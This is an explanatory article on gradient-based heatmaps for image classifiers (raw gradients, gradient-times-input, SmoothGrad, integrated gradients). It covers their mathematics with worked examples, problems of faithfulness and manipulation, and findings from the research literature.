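# Gradient heatmaps for neural networks: raw gradients, gradient-times-input and SmoothGrad

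## What is a gradient heatmap, and what is it supposed to tell us?

A gradient heatmap is a picture that shows how strongly one output of a neural network would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. If the input is a photograph, the heatmap has the same height and width, and a bright pixel marks a spot where a slight change of colour would change the output a lot. Researchers also call it a sensitivity map, saliency map or pixel attribution map. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which are networks that assign photographs to categories such as "gazelle" or "rooster". Researchers hope to learn which parts of a photograph mattered for a given classification.

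The idea predates its use on photographs. *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* (2014) credits Zurada with a "sensitivity analysis" of neural networks, meant to find and delete unimportant inputs, and credits Kjems and colleagues with the first "sensitivity map", in brain imaging.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. A 200-by-200-pixel image has 40,000 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 120,000 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one number, called the class score or logit, for each category. The category with the highest score is the classifier's answer. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) examined a network that produced 1,000 scores for each image, one per category.

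A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum over all classes:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class c and $P_c$ is its probability. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the middle score then drops from 1 to 0, the probability of the top class rises to about 0.79, although its own score has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for using scores when they generated images typical of a class, and they also used scores for their heatmaps. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out a weakness of scores. A feature that raises every class score by the same amount has no effect on the probabilities, but a heatmap of one class score can still highlight it.

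### Derivatives, backpropagation and linear pieces

The partial derivative of a class score with respect to one input value is the rate at which the score changes when that value alone changes by a tiny amount. If raising the red value of one pixel by 0.001 raises the gazelle score by 0.002, the derivative is about 2. Its sign gives the direction of the effect, and its size the strength. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives for every input value, which has 120,000 entries for the image above.

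One could estimate the gradient by nudging each input value in turn and running the network again, which would take 120,000 extra runs. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass. The procedure comes from training, where it gives the derivative of the network's error with respect to each weight (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which determines the direction in which the training program shifts that weight. For a heatmap, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels. It uses the chain rule of calculus, which Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) express in terms of paths in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The derivative for an input value is found by multiplying all the weights and activation-function slopes along each path from that value to the class score, then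 adding up the products.

An activation function is the nonlinear function that each unit of a network applies to the sum it receives. Many image classifiers use the ReLU, max(0, z), which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to 0. Its slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so any path through an inactive unit contributes nothing to the gradient.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to see this:

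$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - 3), \qquad S = 3h_1 + 4h_2$$

At the input (2, 1), the unit $h_1$ has the value 3, $h_2$ is inactive, and the score is 9. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. For $x_2$, the path through $h_1$ contributes −1 × 1 × 3 = −3 and the path through $h_2$ contributes zero, so the derivative is −3. At the input (2, 3.5), both units are active. The path through $h_2$ now contributes 4, so the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is +1. Increasing $x_2$ slightly therefore lowers the score at the first input and raises it at the second.

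As long as no unit switches on or off, the score of a ReLU network is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its gradient does not change. The whole function is made of such linear pieces, which join without a gap, but the gradient can jump at the boundary between two pieces. In the small network, one boundary lies at $x_2 = 3$. With $x_1$ held at 2, moving $x_2$ from 2.9 to 3.1 changes the score only slightly, from 3.3 to 3.1, but the derivative with respect to $x_2$ jumps from −3 to +1. An image classifier has many more units and therefore many more boundaries.

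### The three methods

The raw gradient map, or vanilla gradient, displays the derivatives themselves. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal version 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed the gradient of a class probability as an "explanation vector" for any classifier. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the class scores of a deep image classifier in 2013. Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by the corresponding input value. Shrikumar and colleagues described it in 2016, mainly as a comparison for their own method, DeepLIFT. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced it in *SmoothGrad* (2017) because raw maps tend to be full of bright pixels that look randomly chosen.

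### What would change the score, and what produced it

Someone who asks which pixels mattered may want to know what would change the score (sensitivity) or what produced it (contribution). *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. A sensitivity map addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?", while the more basic question, about contribution, is what makes the image a car at all.

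Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with two investments. Suppose the capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and somebody puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more in the second investment. But the first produced $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second produced $10,000. (The paper prints the smaller contribution as $1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total.) The two rankings are opposite even though the model is linear. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution, but other writers use "global" for a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, so "sensitivity" and "contribution" are safer terms.

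*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map can mark the flower pixels, because changing them in the right way would uncover more of the bird and most probably raise the rooster score. The map correctly shows sensitivity, but a viewer who reads it as showing contribution will wrongly conclude that yellow flowers are evidence of a rooster.

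An attacker uses sensitivity to build an adversarial example, an input changed as little as possible to make the network go wrong. Contribution is closer to what most people expect from an explanation, but unlike sensitivity, it requires a baseline. Saying that an investment produced $105,000, for example, compares it with investing nothing. For a photograph, the equivalent of nothing might be a black image, a grey one or a blurred copy, and the choice affects the measured contributions.

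The raw gradient map measures sensitivity. Basic SmoothGrad also measures sensitivity, but averages it over a neighbourhood of the input. Gradient-times-input is an attempt to measure contribution.

### Clear, stable, faithful

People praise heatmaps for three properties that are easy to confuse. A map is clear when a viewer can recognise shapes in it, ideally the object in the photograph. It is stable when it changes little after a small change to the input, the training data or the training run. It is faithful when it accurately shows what the model relied on for its output.

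A clear heatmap is not necessarily a faithful one, as guided backpropagation shows. This variant discards negative values during the backward pass, and in the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues it gave the sharpest maps, at least on the images where it worked. But when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, guided backpropagation still produced much the same maps. Since the replacement erased everything the networks had learned, those maps cannot tell us much about what a network has learned. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count this result among the strongest pieces of evidence against the method.

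Clear maps can also be unstable. Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al., whose work the same survey reviews, altered images in barely visible ways that changed the heatmap substantially but left the classifier's output almost unchanged.

A stable map need not be faithful. A method that painted the same bright disc in the middle of every photograph would be stable, but its maps would not depend on the network at all. A faithful map can also be unstable. In the small network above, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is −3 on one side of the seam and +1 on the other, so a correct sensitivity map has to jump at the seam.

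Finally, a map can be stable and faithful without being clear. Suppose a linear classifier has large weights at pixels scattered all over the image. Its gradient is the same for every photograph and describes the classifier's sensitivity exactly, but it looks like television static. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the same could be true of deep networks. They wrote that nobody can tell before any test whether the speckle in a raw map comes from the way the network classifies or from something more superficial.

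### Why there is usually no right answer to compare with

We have no correct heatmap to compare a heatmap with, because no one has labelled the pixels that the network used. A person can label the photograph "boat", which lets us check the classifier's answer, but can't tell from the photograph which pixels the network used to reach it. Outlines that people have drawn around the boat do not help much, because they record where the boat is. Sarpong and Commey note that a map can match such an outline perfectly even though the model relied on something outside it.

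Suppose the map for "boat" highlights the water. The network may have learned to rely on water because the boats in its training photographs were floating, in which case the map is right and reveals a fault in the network. Or the network may use the hull, in which case the map is wrong. Ancona and colleagues say heatmaps are hard to evaluate because errors of the model and errors of the explanation method look alike.

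In practice, researchers have often judged heatmaps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues, who acknowledge that no ground truth exists, inspected a random sample of 200 images and checked, among other things, whether the highlights lay on the object rather than the background. This is a fair test of clarity but a biased test of faithfulness to the network. Ancona and colleagues point out that people favour maps that match their expectations, and may mark down a method that reflects the network more closely. Ground truth is available in some cases. A linear model's behaviour can be read from its formula, and researchers can plant a telltale feature in the training data and verify that the model has come to depend on it.

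### Choices behind every map

Without a right answer to appeal to, the definition of a method carries a lot of weight. Sarpong and Commey, in their survey of 2026, put the point bluntly: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They trace the differences between methods to five choices:

- the value function, which fixes what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, that is, the baseline
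- the path from the baseline to the input along which a method collects gradients
- the perturbation distribution, which fixes what altered inputs count as nearby
- the conservation rule, which fixes what quantity a method passes back from layer to layer

Their smallest example is a model that multiplies two inputs, $f = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. They apply integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by each feature's change from the baseline. Two baselines give different results, and both are correct. With the baseline (0, 0), each input receives a credit of one half. With the baseline (1, 0), the second input receives all the credit, because only that input differs from the baseline.

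The simple methods also involve such choices, though their formulas make the choices easy to overlook. The raw gradient needs no baseline, but it describes only an infinitely small neighbourhood of the input. Gradient-times-input uses zero as its baseline, whatever colour zero represents in the data. SmoothGrad users have to choose how much noise to add.

Krishna and colleagues, whom the survey cites, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods share the same choices, and otherwise reflects those choices. This seems right, and readers can check it against the formulas without relying on the survey's selection of papers. But it doesn't settle whether a map with fully stated choices is useful for a user's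 purpose.

The survey ends with a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, presented as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. The items include the exact output under study (class score or probability), the baseline, the number of random samples, and whether the displayed values are signed, absolute or clipped. The survey's own formula for SmoothGrad shows why such details matter. It averages the absolute values of the gradients, whereas Smilkov and colleagues defined the method in 2017 as an average of the signed gradients, in which positive and negative values can cancel.

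## How is a raw gradient map computed, and what does it measure?

The raw gradient map began as a proposal for classifiers of every kind, most of which had nothing to do with photographs. For a classifier with two classes, Baehrens and colleagues took the probability of the positive class and differentiated it with respect to each feature of the input, so a positive derivative counts in favour of that class. (For more than two classes they differentiated the probability that the input does not belong to the predicted class, so there a positive entry counts against the prediction.)

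Their largest test concerned mutagenicity, the tendency of a chemical to cause mutations in DNA. They trained a model on 2,000 compounds, using counts of 142 molecular fragments as features, and computed the gradient for 4,512 other compounds. Chemists already knew that ten of the fragments were toxic and five were detoxifying. When all 142 were ranked by average derivative, nine of the ten toxic fragments came near the top (mean rank 19) and the five detoxifying ones came near the bottom (mean rank 138). The tenth toxic fragment, which occurs in very few of the compounds, came 81st. Epoxides make most molecules more mutagenic but don't have this effect on steroids. The gradients reflected this exception, since the derivative for the epoxide feature was just below zero for almost all steroids containing an epoxide.

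These results are encouraging, but they test the model and the gradient together. If the ranking had contradicted the chemistry, the error could have come from either one. The derivative is also slightly odd here, since it describes the effect of a tiny change in the number of epoxides, and a molecule can only contain a whole number of them.

Some classifiers output only a label, which has no useful derivative. For these, Baehrens and colleagues trained a second classifier to imitate the first, then differentiated the second. Neural networks don't need this step, because backpropagation computes the derivatives of their scores directly.

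### From a linear model to a deep network

Simonyan and colleagues started from a model simple enough to read off. Suppose the score of class c is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image as a list of numbers, $w_c$ holds one weight for each number, and $b_c$ is a constant. If two pixels change by the same amount, one with a weight of 5 moves the score five times as far as one with a weight of 1, so the absolute sizes of the weights rank the pixels by their effect on the score. This ranking only works if all inputs share a scale, as pixel values do. A loan applicant's age and income are on different scales, and measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would multiply its derivative by a thousand.

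The score of a deep network is not a weighted sum of the pixels. Close to one particular image $I_0$, however, a weighted sum can stand in for it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^{\top}(I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The gradient $w$ takes the place of the weights and must be recomputed for each new image. Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted a large derivative as a sign that a small change to that pixel would affect the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object.

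A network with two inputs and a single ReLU unit shows both the calculation and its reach:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

Write $z = 1 - x_1 - x_2$ for the sum that enters the unit and $h = \max(0, z)$ for what comes out. At the input (0.3, 0.2), both z and h are 0.5, and the output is 0.5. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_1} = (-1)\cdot 1\cdot(-1) = 1$$

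The middle factor is 1 because the unit is active. The calculation for $x_2$ is identical, so the gradient is (1, 1). Raising $x_1$ from 0.3 to 0.31 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.51, which matches the derivative of 1 for $x_1$.

The Taylor expansion around this point is $x_1 + x_2$. At (0.5, 0.4) it gives 0.9, which is the network's exact output. At (0.9, 0.8) it gives 1.7, but the network returns 1. This is because the unit switches off once the two inputs add up to more than 1, after which both derivatives are zero. The gradient at (0.3, 0.2) does not show where that happens.

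### The recipe for a photograph

For an image classifier, Simonyan and colleagues computed the map as follows:

1. Run the network on the photograph and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Run one backward pass from that class score down to the pixels. This yields a derivative for the red, green and blue value of every pixel.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. Keep the largest of the three absolute values at each pixel, and display it as brightness.

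If the derivatives at one pixel are 0.5 for red, −0.8 for green and 0.1 for blue, the map has the value 0.8 there. Adding the signed values would give −0.2, and the pixel would look much less important. The classifier worked on ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, so Simonyan and colleagues averaged the ten resulting maps to make each published picture.

Smilkov and colleagues found that the way derivatives are converted into colours, including whether their signs are kept, can greatly affect the viewer's impression. In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive derivative consistently means that making the pixel whiter would support the class. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the sign there depends on the surroundings. Brighter ball pixels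 would raise the ball score for a white ball on a dark background but lower it for a dark ball on a bright background. A signed map would therefore show the two balls with opposite signs, even though both affect the classifier's output.

Taking absolute values can also make a map more accurate, which a clearer picture does not guarantee. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with a backdoor, a pattern that makes the network assign any image containing it to a class the attacker chose. Because the pattern causes the wrong answer, they knew which pixels a good map should highlight. They tested the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and a third gradient method on three image collections, and all three methods did better with absolute values, probably because ranking pixels by signed value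 puts those with strongly negative derivatives last, however much they matter.

The other decision is how to handle outliers, since a few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest. If the largest value in a map is 50 and most others lie below 1, a scale that runs from black at 0 to white at 50 leaves nearly everything black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore capped the values at the 99th percentile. The cap makes the rest of the map visible but hides differences among the strongest pixels. In an image of 200 by 200 pixels, the top 400 all appear equally white. Because each map has its own scale, pixels that are equally bright in two maps can have different derivatives.

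### Can the map locate an object?

Simonyan and colleagues tested their expectation that the map would show the object's position by entering the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, in which a program had to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Their network had learned only from category labels, not boxes.

They treated the brightest 5% of the pixels in a map as samples of the object and the darkest 30% as samples of the background. They built a colour model from each set of samples, and a segmentation program called GraphCut used these models to divide the whole image into object and background. They then drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. They repeated this for the five classes with the highest scores. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had used box annotations in training. It was slightly better than the 50.0%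 of their own entry from the year before, an older type of system that had also been trained with box annotations.

So the gradient of a network trained only on labels carries usable information about where the object is, though it is hard to tell how much. The procedure used GraphCut because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, and the colour models had to fill in the rest. Some of the errors may have come from the classifier, whose top five predictions missed the correct category for 17.7% of the validation images. Simonyan and colleagues reported no control that started the same procedure from a map unrelated to the network, such as a bright disc in the middle of the image. Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, so a disc might have done reasonably well.

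Even perfect boxes around whole dogs would not have shown whether the maps were faithful to the network. If a network recognises dogs by their ears alone, its map should cover only the ears.

### The same classifier with a different map

There is a more basic objection to maps of class scores. As Shrikumar and colleagues had noticed, a feature that raises every class score equally has no effect on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, drew the full consequence. Take any function g(x) of the image and add it to all the class scores. In the softmax, the extra factor cancels:

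$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}} = P_c(x)$$

All probabilities and decisions stay the same for every possible image, but the gradient of the class score changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, where $g$ is arbitrary.

Suppose the output f of the small network with one ReLU unit is the score of class A, and class B always has the score 0. At (0.3, 0.2) the scores are 0.5 and 0, class A has a probability of about 0.62, and the map for A is (1, 1). Adding $g = 3x_2 - x_1$ to both scores changes them to 0.8 and 0.3, and the map for A becomes (0, 4). The first input now has a value of 0 in the map, even though the probability of A is still about 0.62 and the classifier behaves exactly as before.

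The same trick works on photographs. The map of one photograph will show a teapot if g is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights equal to the teapot picture minus the original gradient.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, a standard image classifier. They used Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse heatmap from gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. They increased every class score by ten times the summed activations at the top left position of that layer. The heatmaps for a football, a maze and a dog then all lit up in the top left corner, but the probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the change, because the training error depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero.

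Someone with access to a public model could make such a change, and users who checked only the model's answers would not notice. Lerma and Lucas also consider it conceivable that ordinary training produces something similar by accident. Their experiment shows that a misleading network can exist, but not how often one arises without sabotage. In practice, the maps of ordinary networks tend to correspond roughly to the object. If the training error does not constrain g, that correspondence needs an explanation.

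### An implicit model of what images look like

Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that the class scores of a classifier also define a density model, a function that assigns each image a value for how probable such an image is. They read $e^{S_c(x)}$, up to a constant factor, as the probability density of images x of class c. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these densities back into the softmax probabilities, so the reading is consistent with the way the classifier works. It also gives the raw gradient a different meaning:

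$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x S_c(x)$$

On this reading, the gazelle map shows which pixel changes would make the photograph a more or less typical picture of a gazelle, which is different from showing what separates gazelles from other animals. Adding $g(x)$ to every score multiplies each class's density by the same factor, $e^{g(x)}$. This changes which images count as typical but not which class is most probable.

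Their hypothesis was that maps look sensible when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test it they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. One version included score matching, a technique that pulls the gradient of the model's log density towards that of the data. It minimises the following average over real images, where the first term is the sum of the second derivatives:

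$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{tr}\nabla_x^2 \log p(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert\nabla_x \log p(x)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Another version pushed the second derivatives the opposite way, to make the density worse. A third penalized the size of the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret measured the quality of each density by starting from random inputs, adjusting them step by step to raise one class score, and counting how many of the resulting images an independent classifier assigned to the intended class.

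| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| With a gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| With score matching reversed | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The maps followed the same pattern. The networks with score matching or a gradient penalty produced maps that looked more like the objects, and the reversed version produced the noisiest maps. Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that ranked lowest in each map with the image's average value and measured how much accuracy the network kept. The networks with score matching or a gradient penalty again kept the most accuracy, and the reversed version kept the least.

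This supports the hypothesis, but smaller and steadier gradients might also explain the better maps, with the density improving at the same time. The second term of the score matching formula penalises gradient size, and the plain gradient penalty produced the more recognisable images even though it was not designed to improve the density. The ordinary network also rated noisy images as more probable than real ones, so its implicit density can match the real distribution only in part. Srinivas and Fleuret did not explain why ordinary training would produce any match.

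One experiment used the maps of all four networks to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's input. The maps from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks predicted the ordinary network's behaviour better than its own gradients did. This is awkward for heatmaps in general, because a map can evidently do well on such a test by separating object from background, whichever network it comes from.

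They advised practitioners to avoid using gradients of class scores for interpretation, or at least to use them only on networks trained with one of these two additions.

### Differentiating the probability instead

An obvious remedy is to return to what Baehrens and colleagues did and differentiate the probability. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k\,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k)$$

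Adding the same function to all scores leaves the differences between them unchanged. In the two-class example, the probability gradient is about (0.235, 0.235) both before and after adding g. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same formula for Grad-CAM heatmaps and points out that the subtraction is useful when the map of one class also highlights a region that belongs to another, because it removes that region's influence.

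A gradient map can also use the gradient of the training loss, which for the correct class is $-\log P_c$. This gradient is the probability gradient divided by $-P_c$. The divisor is the same for every pixel in a given image, so the two maps are identical after taking absolute values and adjusting brightness.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour using the gradients of probabilities over those of pre-softmax scores. Training adjusts the network only through the probabilities, and the gradient of the correct class's probability alone captures the full effect of an input on the loss. Getting the same information from scores requires the gradients of every class's score. They make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, which can also affect the raw gradient.

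With two classes, the formula reduces to $P_c(1 - P_c)$ times the difference of the score gradients. At a probability of 0.9999, the first factor is about 0.0001. Brightening the map makes such small values visible, but it also brightens any noise. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that for very confident predictions, noise left over from training can easily outweigh the gradient of the loss.

The probability map also measures something narrower, which may or may not be a defect depending on what the viewer wants to know. Suppose the network gives "rooster" a probability of 0.99, "hen" 0.009 and everything else together 0.001. The comparison of rooster with hen then gets nine tenths of the weight in the sum. Feathers that raise both scores equally will be faint in the map, although they may be why the network did not output "boat".

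The gradient of the loss can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid oscillation, $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, this changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change a derivative by as much as 10. This objection is weaker than the one against scores, because the oscillation slightly changes the classifier's output, while adding g to the scores leaves it unchanged.

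In backdoor experiments, Yang and colleagues replaced the highlighted pixels with those of the clean image and checked how often the backdoor still worked. By this measure, gradient methods sometimes did better with scores and sometimes with probabilities. Scores were better for locating the pattern's pixels, and the gap between the two options shrank as the number of classes grew. The freedom to add g evidently had not made these networks' score maps useless. For a model from an untrusted source, however, the probability is the safer choice, and computing both maps takes only one more backward pass.

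### What one gradient reveals about the rest of the function

Even a gradient of the right output describes the network only at a single point. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked when such a gradient allows any conclusion about the function elsewhere. They start with the set of all functions that fit what an observer already knows, including the output at $x_0$, and then keep only those that also have the reported gradient at $x_0$. They call the gradient informative if this smaller set is less complex than the original one.

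They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs $x_i$, flip a coin for each to get a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, and look for the function in the set $\mathcal{F}$ that matches the labels best. The average quality of the best match is the Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

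The gradient is informative if the observer knows that the function is linear, because the output and gradient at one point then determine the function completely. But it is not informative at all when the observer knows only that the function is differentiable and bounded. The proof takes the function that best fits the coin flips and changes it in a tiny region around $x_0$ so that its gradient at $x_0$ equals the reported one. The random inputs almost certainly lie outside that region, so the changed function fits just as well.

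The negative result also holds for functions that stay close to a linear function but may have tiny, steep ripples. Limiting steepness alone does not help, since a function can still turn sharply within a small region. Gradients become informative once there is also a limit on how fast they change. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the Taylor prediction at a distance r from $x_0$ is off by at most $\beta r^2/2$.

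ReLU networks violate that condition because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, but Günther and colleagues prove similar negative results for some classes of piecewise linear functions. These theorems cover only what follows from the stated knowledge, and someone who also knows the architecture, training data and training procedure can rule out many of the contrived functions that the proofs rely on. The definition of "informative" is also all-or-nothing, so a gradient that meets it may still reveal very little. Günther and colleagues worked with tabular data and left a close study of image classifiers to later research.

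They also propose fixing this by reporting a region around the input and a bound on how fast the gradient changes inside it. The gradient is then informative even if we otherwise know only a limit on the function's steepness. Such a region is easy to find for the network with one ReLU unit. The unit switches off along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, which is about 0.35 away from (0.3, 0.2), so the gradient is exactly (1, 1) everywhere within that distance. An image classifier has so many units that one may switch on or off after a change to the image too small for a person to see.

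## What changes when the gradient is multiplied by the input?

Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative of the class score, with its sign, by the corresponding input value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

The result $R_i$ estimates how much feature i contributed to the score of class c. A positive value supports the class and a negative one counts against it. Contributions can be added, so Shrikumar and colleagues summed the products for red, green and blue at each pixel and displayed the positive totals.

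### Estimating the effect of removing a feature

The formula follows from the first-order Taylor expansion. Let $x_{[i=0]}$ be the input with feature i set to zero and everything else left alone. The step from $x$ to $x_{[i=0]}$ changes only feature i, by $-x_i$, so

$$S_c(x_{[i=0]}) \approx S_c(x) - x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[i=0]}) \approx x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

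The left side of the second formula is how much the score falls when the feature is set to zero. A method called occlusion measures this drop exactly, but it needs a separate run of the network for every feature. Gradient-times-input estimates the drop for all features from one backward pass.

In a linear model, the slope stays the same as an input falls to zero, so the estimate is exact. For the two investments, the products equal the contributions of $105,000 and $10,000. The network with one ReLU unit, $f = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, behaves like a linear model near (0.3, 0.2). Its gradient there is (1, 1), so the products are 0.3 and 0.2. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2, and setting $x_2$ to zero instead lowers it by 0.2. The products also add up to the output, 0.5.

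The estimate can be wrong if a unit switches on or off as an input is reduced to zero. The earlier network with two hidden units, $S = 3\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2) + 4\max(0, x_2 - 3)$, has the gradient (6, −3) at (2, 1), so the products are 12 and −3. The product for $x_2$ is exact, but setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score by only 9, not 12, because the first unit switches off once $x_1$ falls below 0.5.

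Ancona and colleagues checked such estimates on trained networks by setting random groups of features to zero and comparing the change in the score with the sum of the group's estimated contributions. In a small digit classifier with tanh units, gradient-times-input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient methods. In Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, all the gradient methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a contribution.

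### When the contributions add up to the output

At (2, 1) one of the two estimates is wrong, yet their sum, 12 − 3 = 9, is exactly the output. This happens in every ReLU network without biases. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum, such as the −3 in the second hidden unit, which is inactive at (2, 1) and so has no effect there. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, base the proof on what happens when the whole input is scaled up or down:

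1. Multiply every input value by a positive number k. Without biases, every weighted sum in the first layer also becomes k times as large. None of them changes sign, so the same units stay active and pass on k times as much. The same holds in each later layer, and therefore $f(kx) = k f(x)$.
2. Differentiate both sides with respect to k. The right side gives $f(x)$. By the chain rule, the left side gives the sum of each $x_i$ times the derivative for feature i, taken at the point $kx$.
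3. Set k to 1:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = x \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

A network without biases returns 0 for an input of zeros, so attributions that sum to its output satisfy completeness with zero as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey write that gradient-times-input satisfies completeness only for linear functions, but it also does so for some nonlinear ones.

Biases break the first step, because they do not grow with the input. At (2, 3.5) both hidden units are active, the output is 3.5 and the gradient is (6, 1). The products are 12 and 3.5, which add up to 15.5. The missing −12 is the bias of −3 multiplied by its own derivative, 4. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this correction always works:

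$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

The network with one ReLU unit has two biases. At (0.3, 0.2), their terms are +1 and −1, and the gradient-times-input products sum to the output only because these terms cancel. At (0.9, 0.8), the gradient is zero, so both products are zero and the bias terms account for the entire output of 1.

Practical networks have substantial bias terms. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using averages recorded in training. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these averages act as hidden biases, often much larger than the explicit ones. Their method, FullGrad, adds a map of the bias terms from each layer to the gradient-times-input map. The original values in these maps sum to the class score, but Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values and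 rescale each map before adding them, so the values in the displayed heatmap do not.

### Integrated gradients

Gradient-times-input uses the slope at the input alone. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), uses the average slope on the straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

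The contributions from integrated gradients always add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging about 20 to 300 gradients taken along the line from the baseline to the input. Gradient-times-input is the crudest version, with a baseline of zero and a single gradient taken at the input.

Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients agree exactly if the gradient is constant between zero and the input. This is true of linear models and also of ReLU networks without biases, since shrinking the input towards zero does not switch any unit on or off. With biases, the two methods can disagree even about the sign of a contribution. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3.5), the second hidden unit is active only for the last seventh of the way, so the average derivative for $x_2$ is about −2.4, although the derivative at (2,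 3.5) is +1. Integrated gradients therefore gives $x_2$ a contribution of −8.5, compared with +3.5 for gradient-times-input. Here integrated gradients matches the effect of removing $x_2$, which would raise the score from 3.5 to 12.

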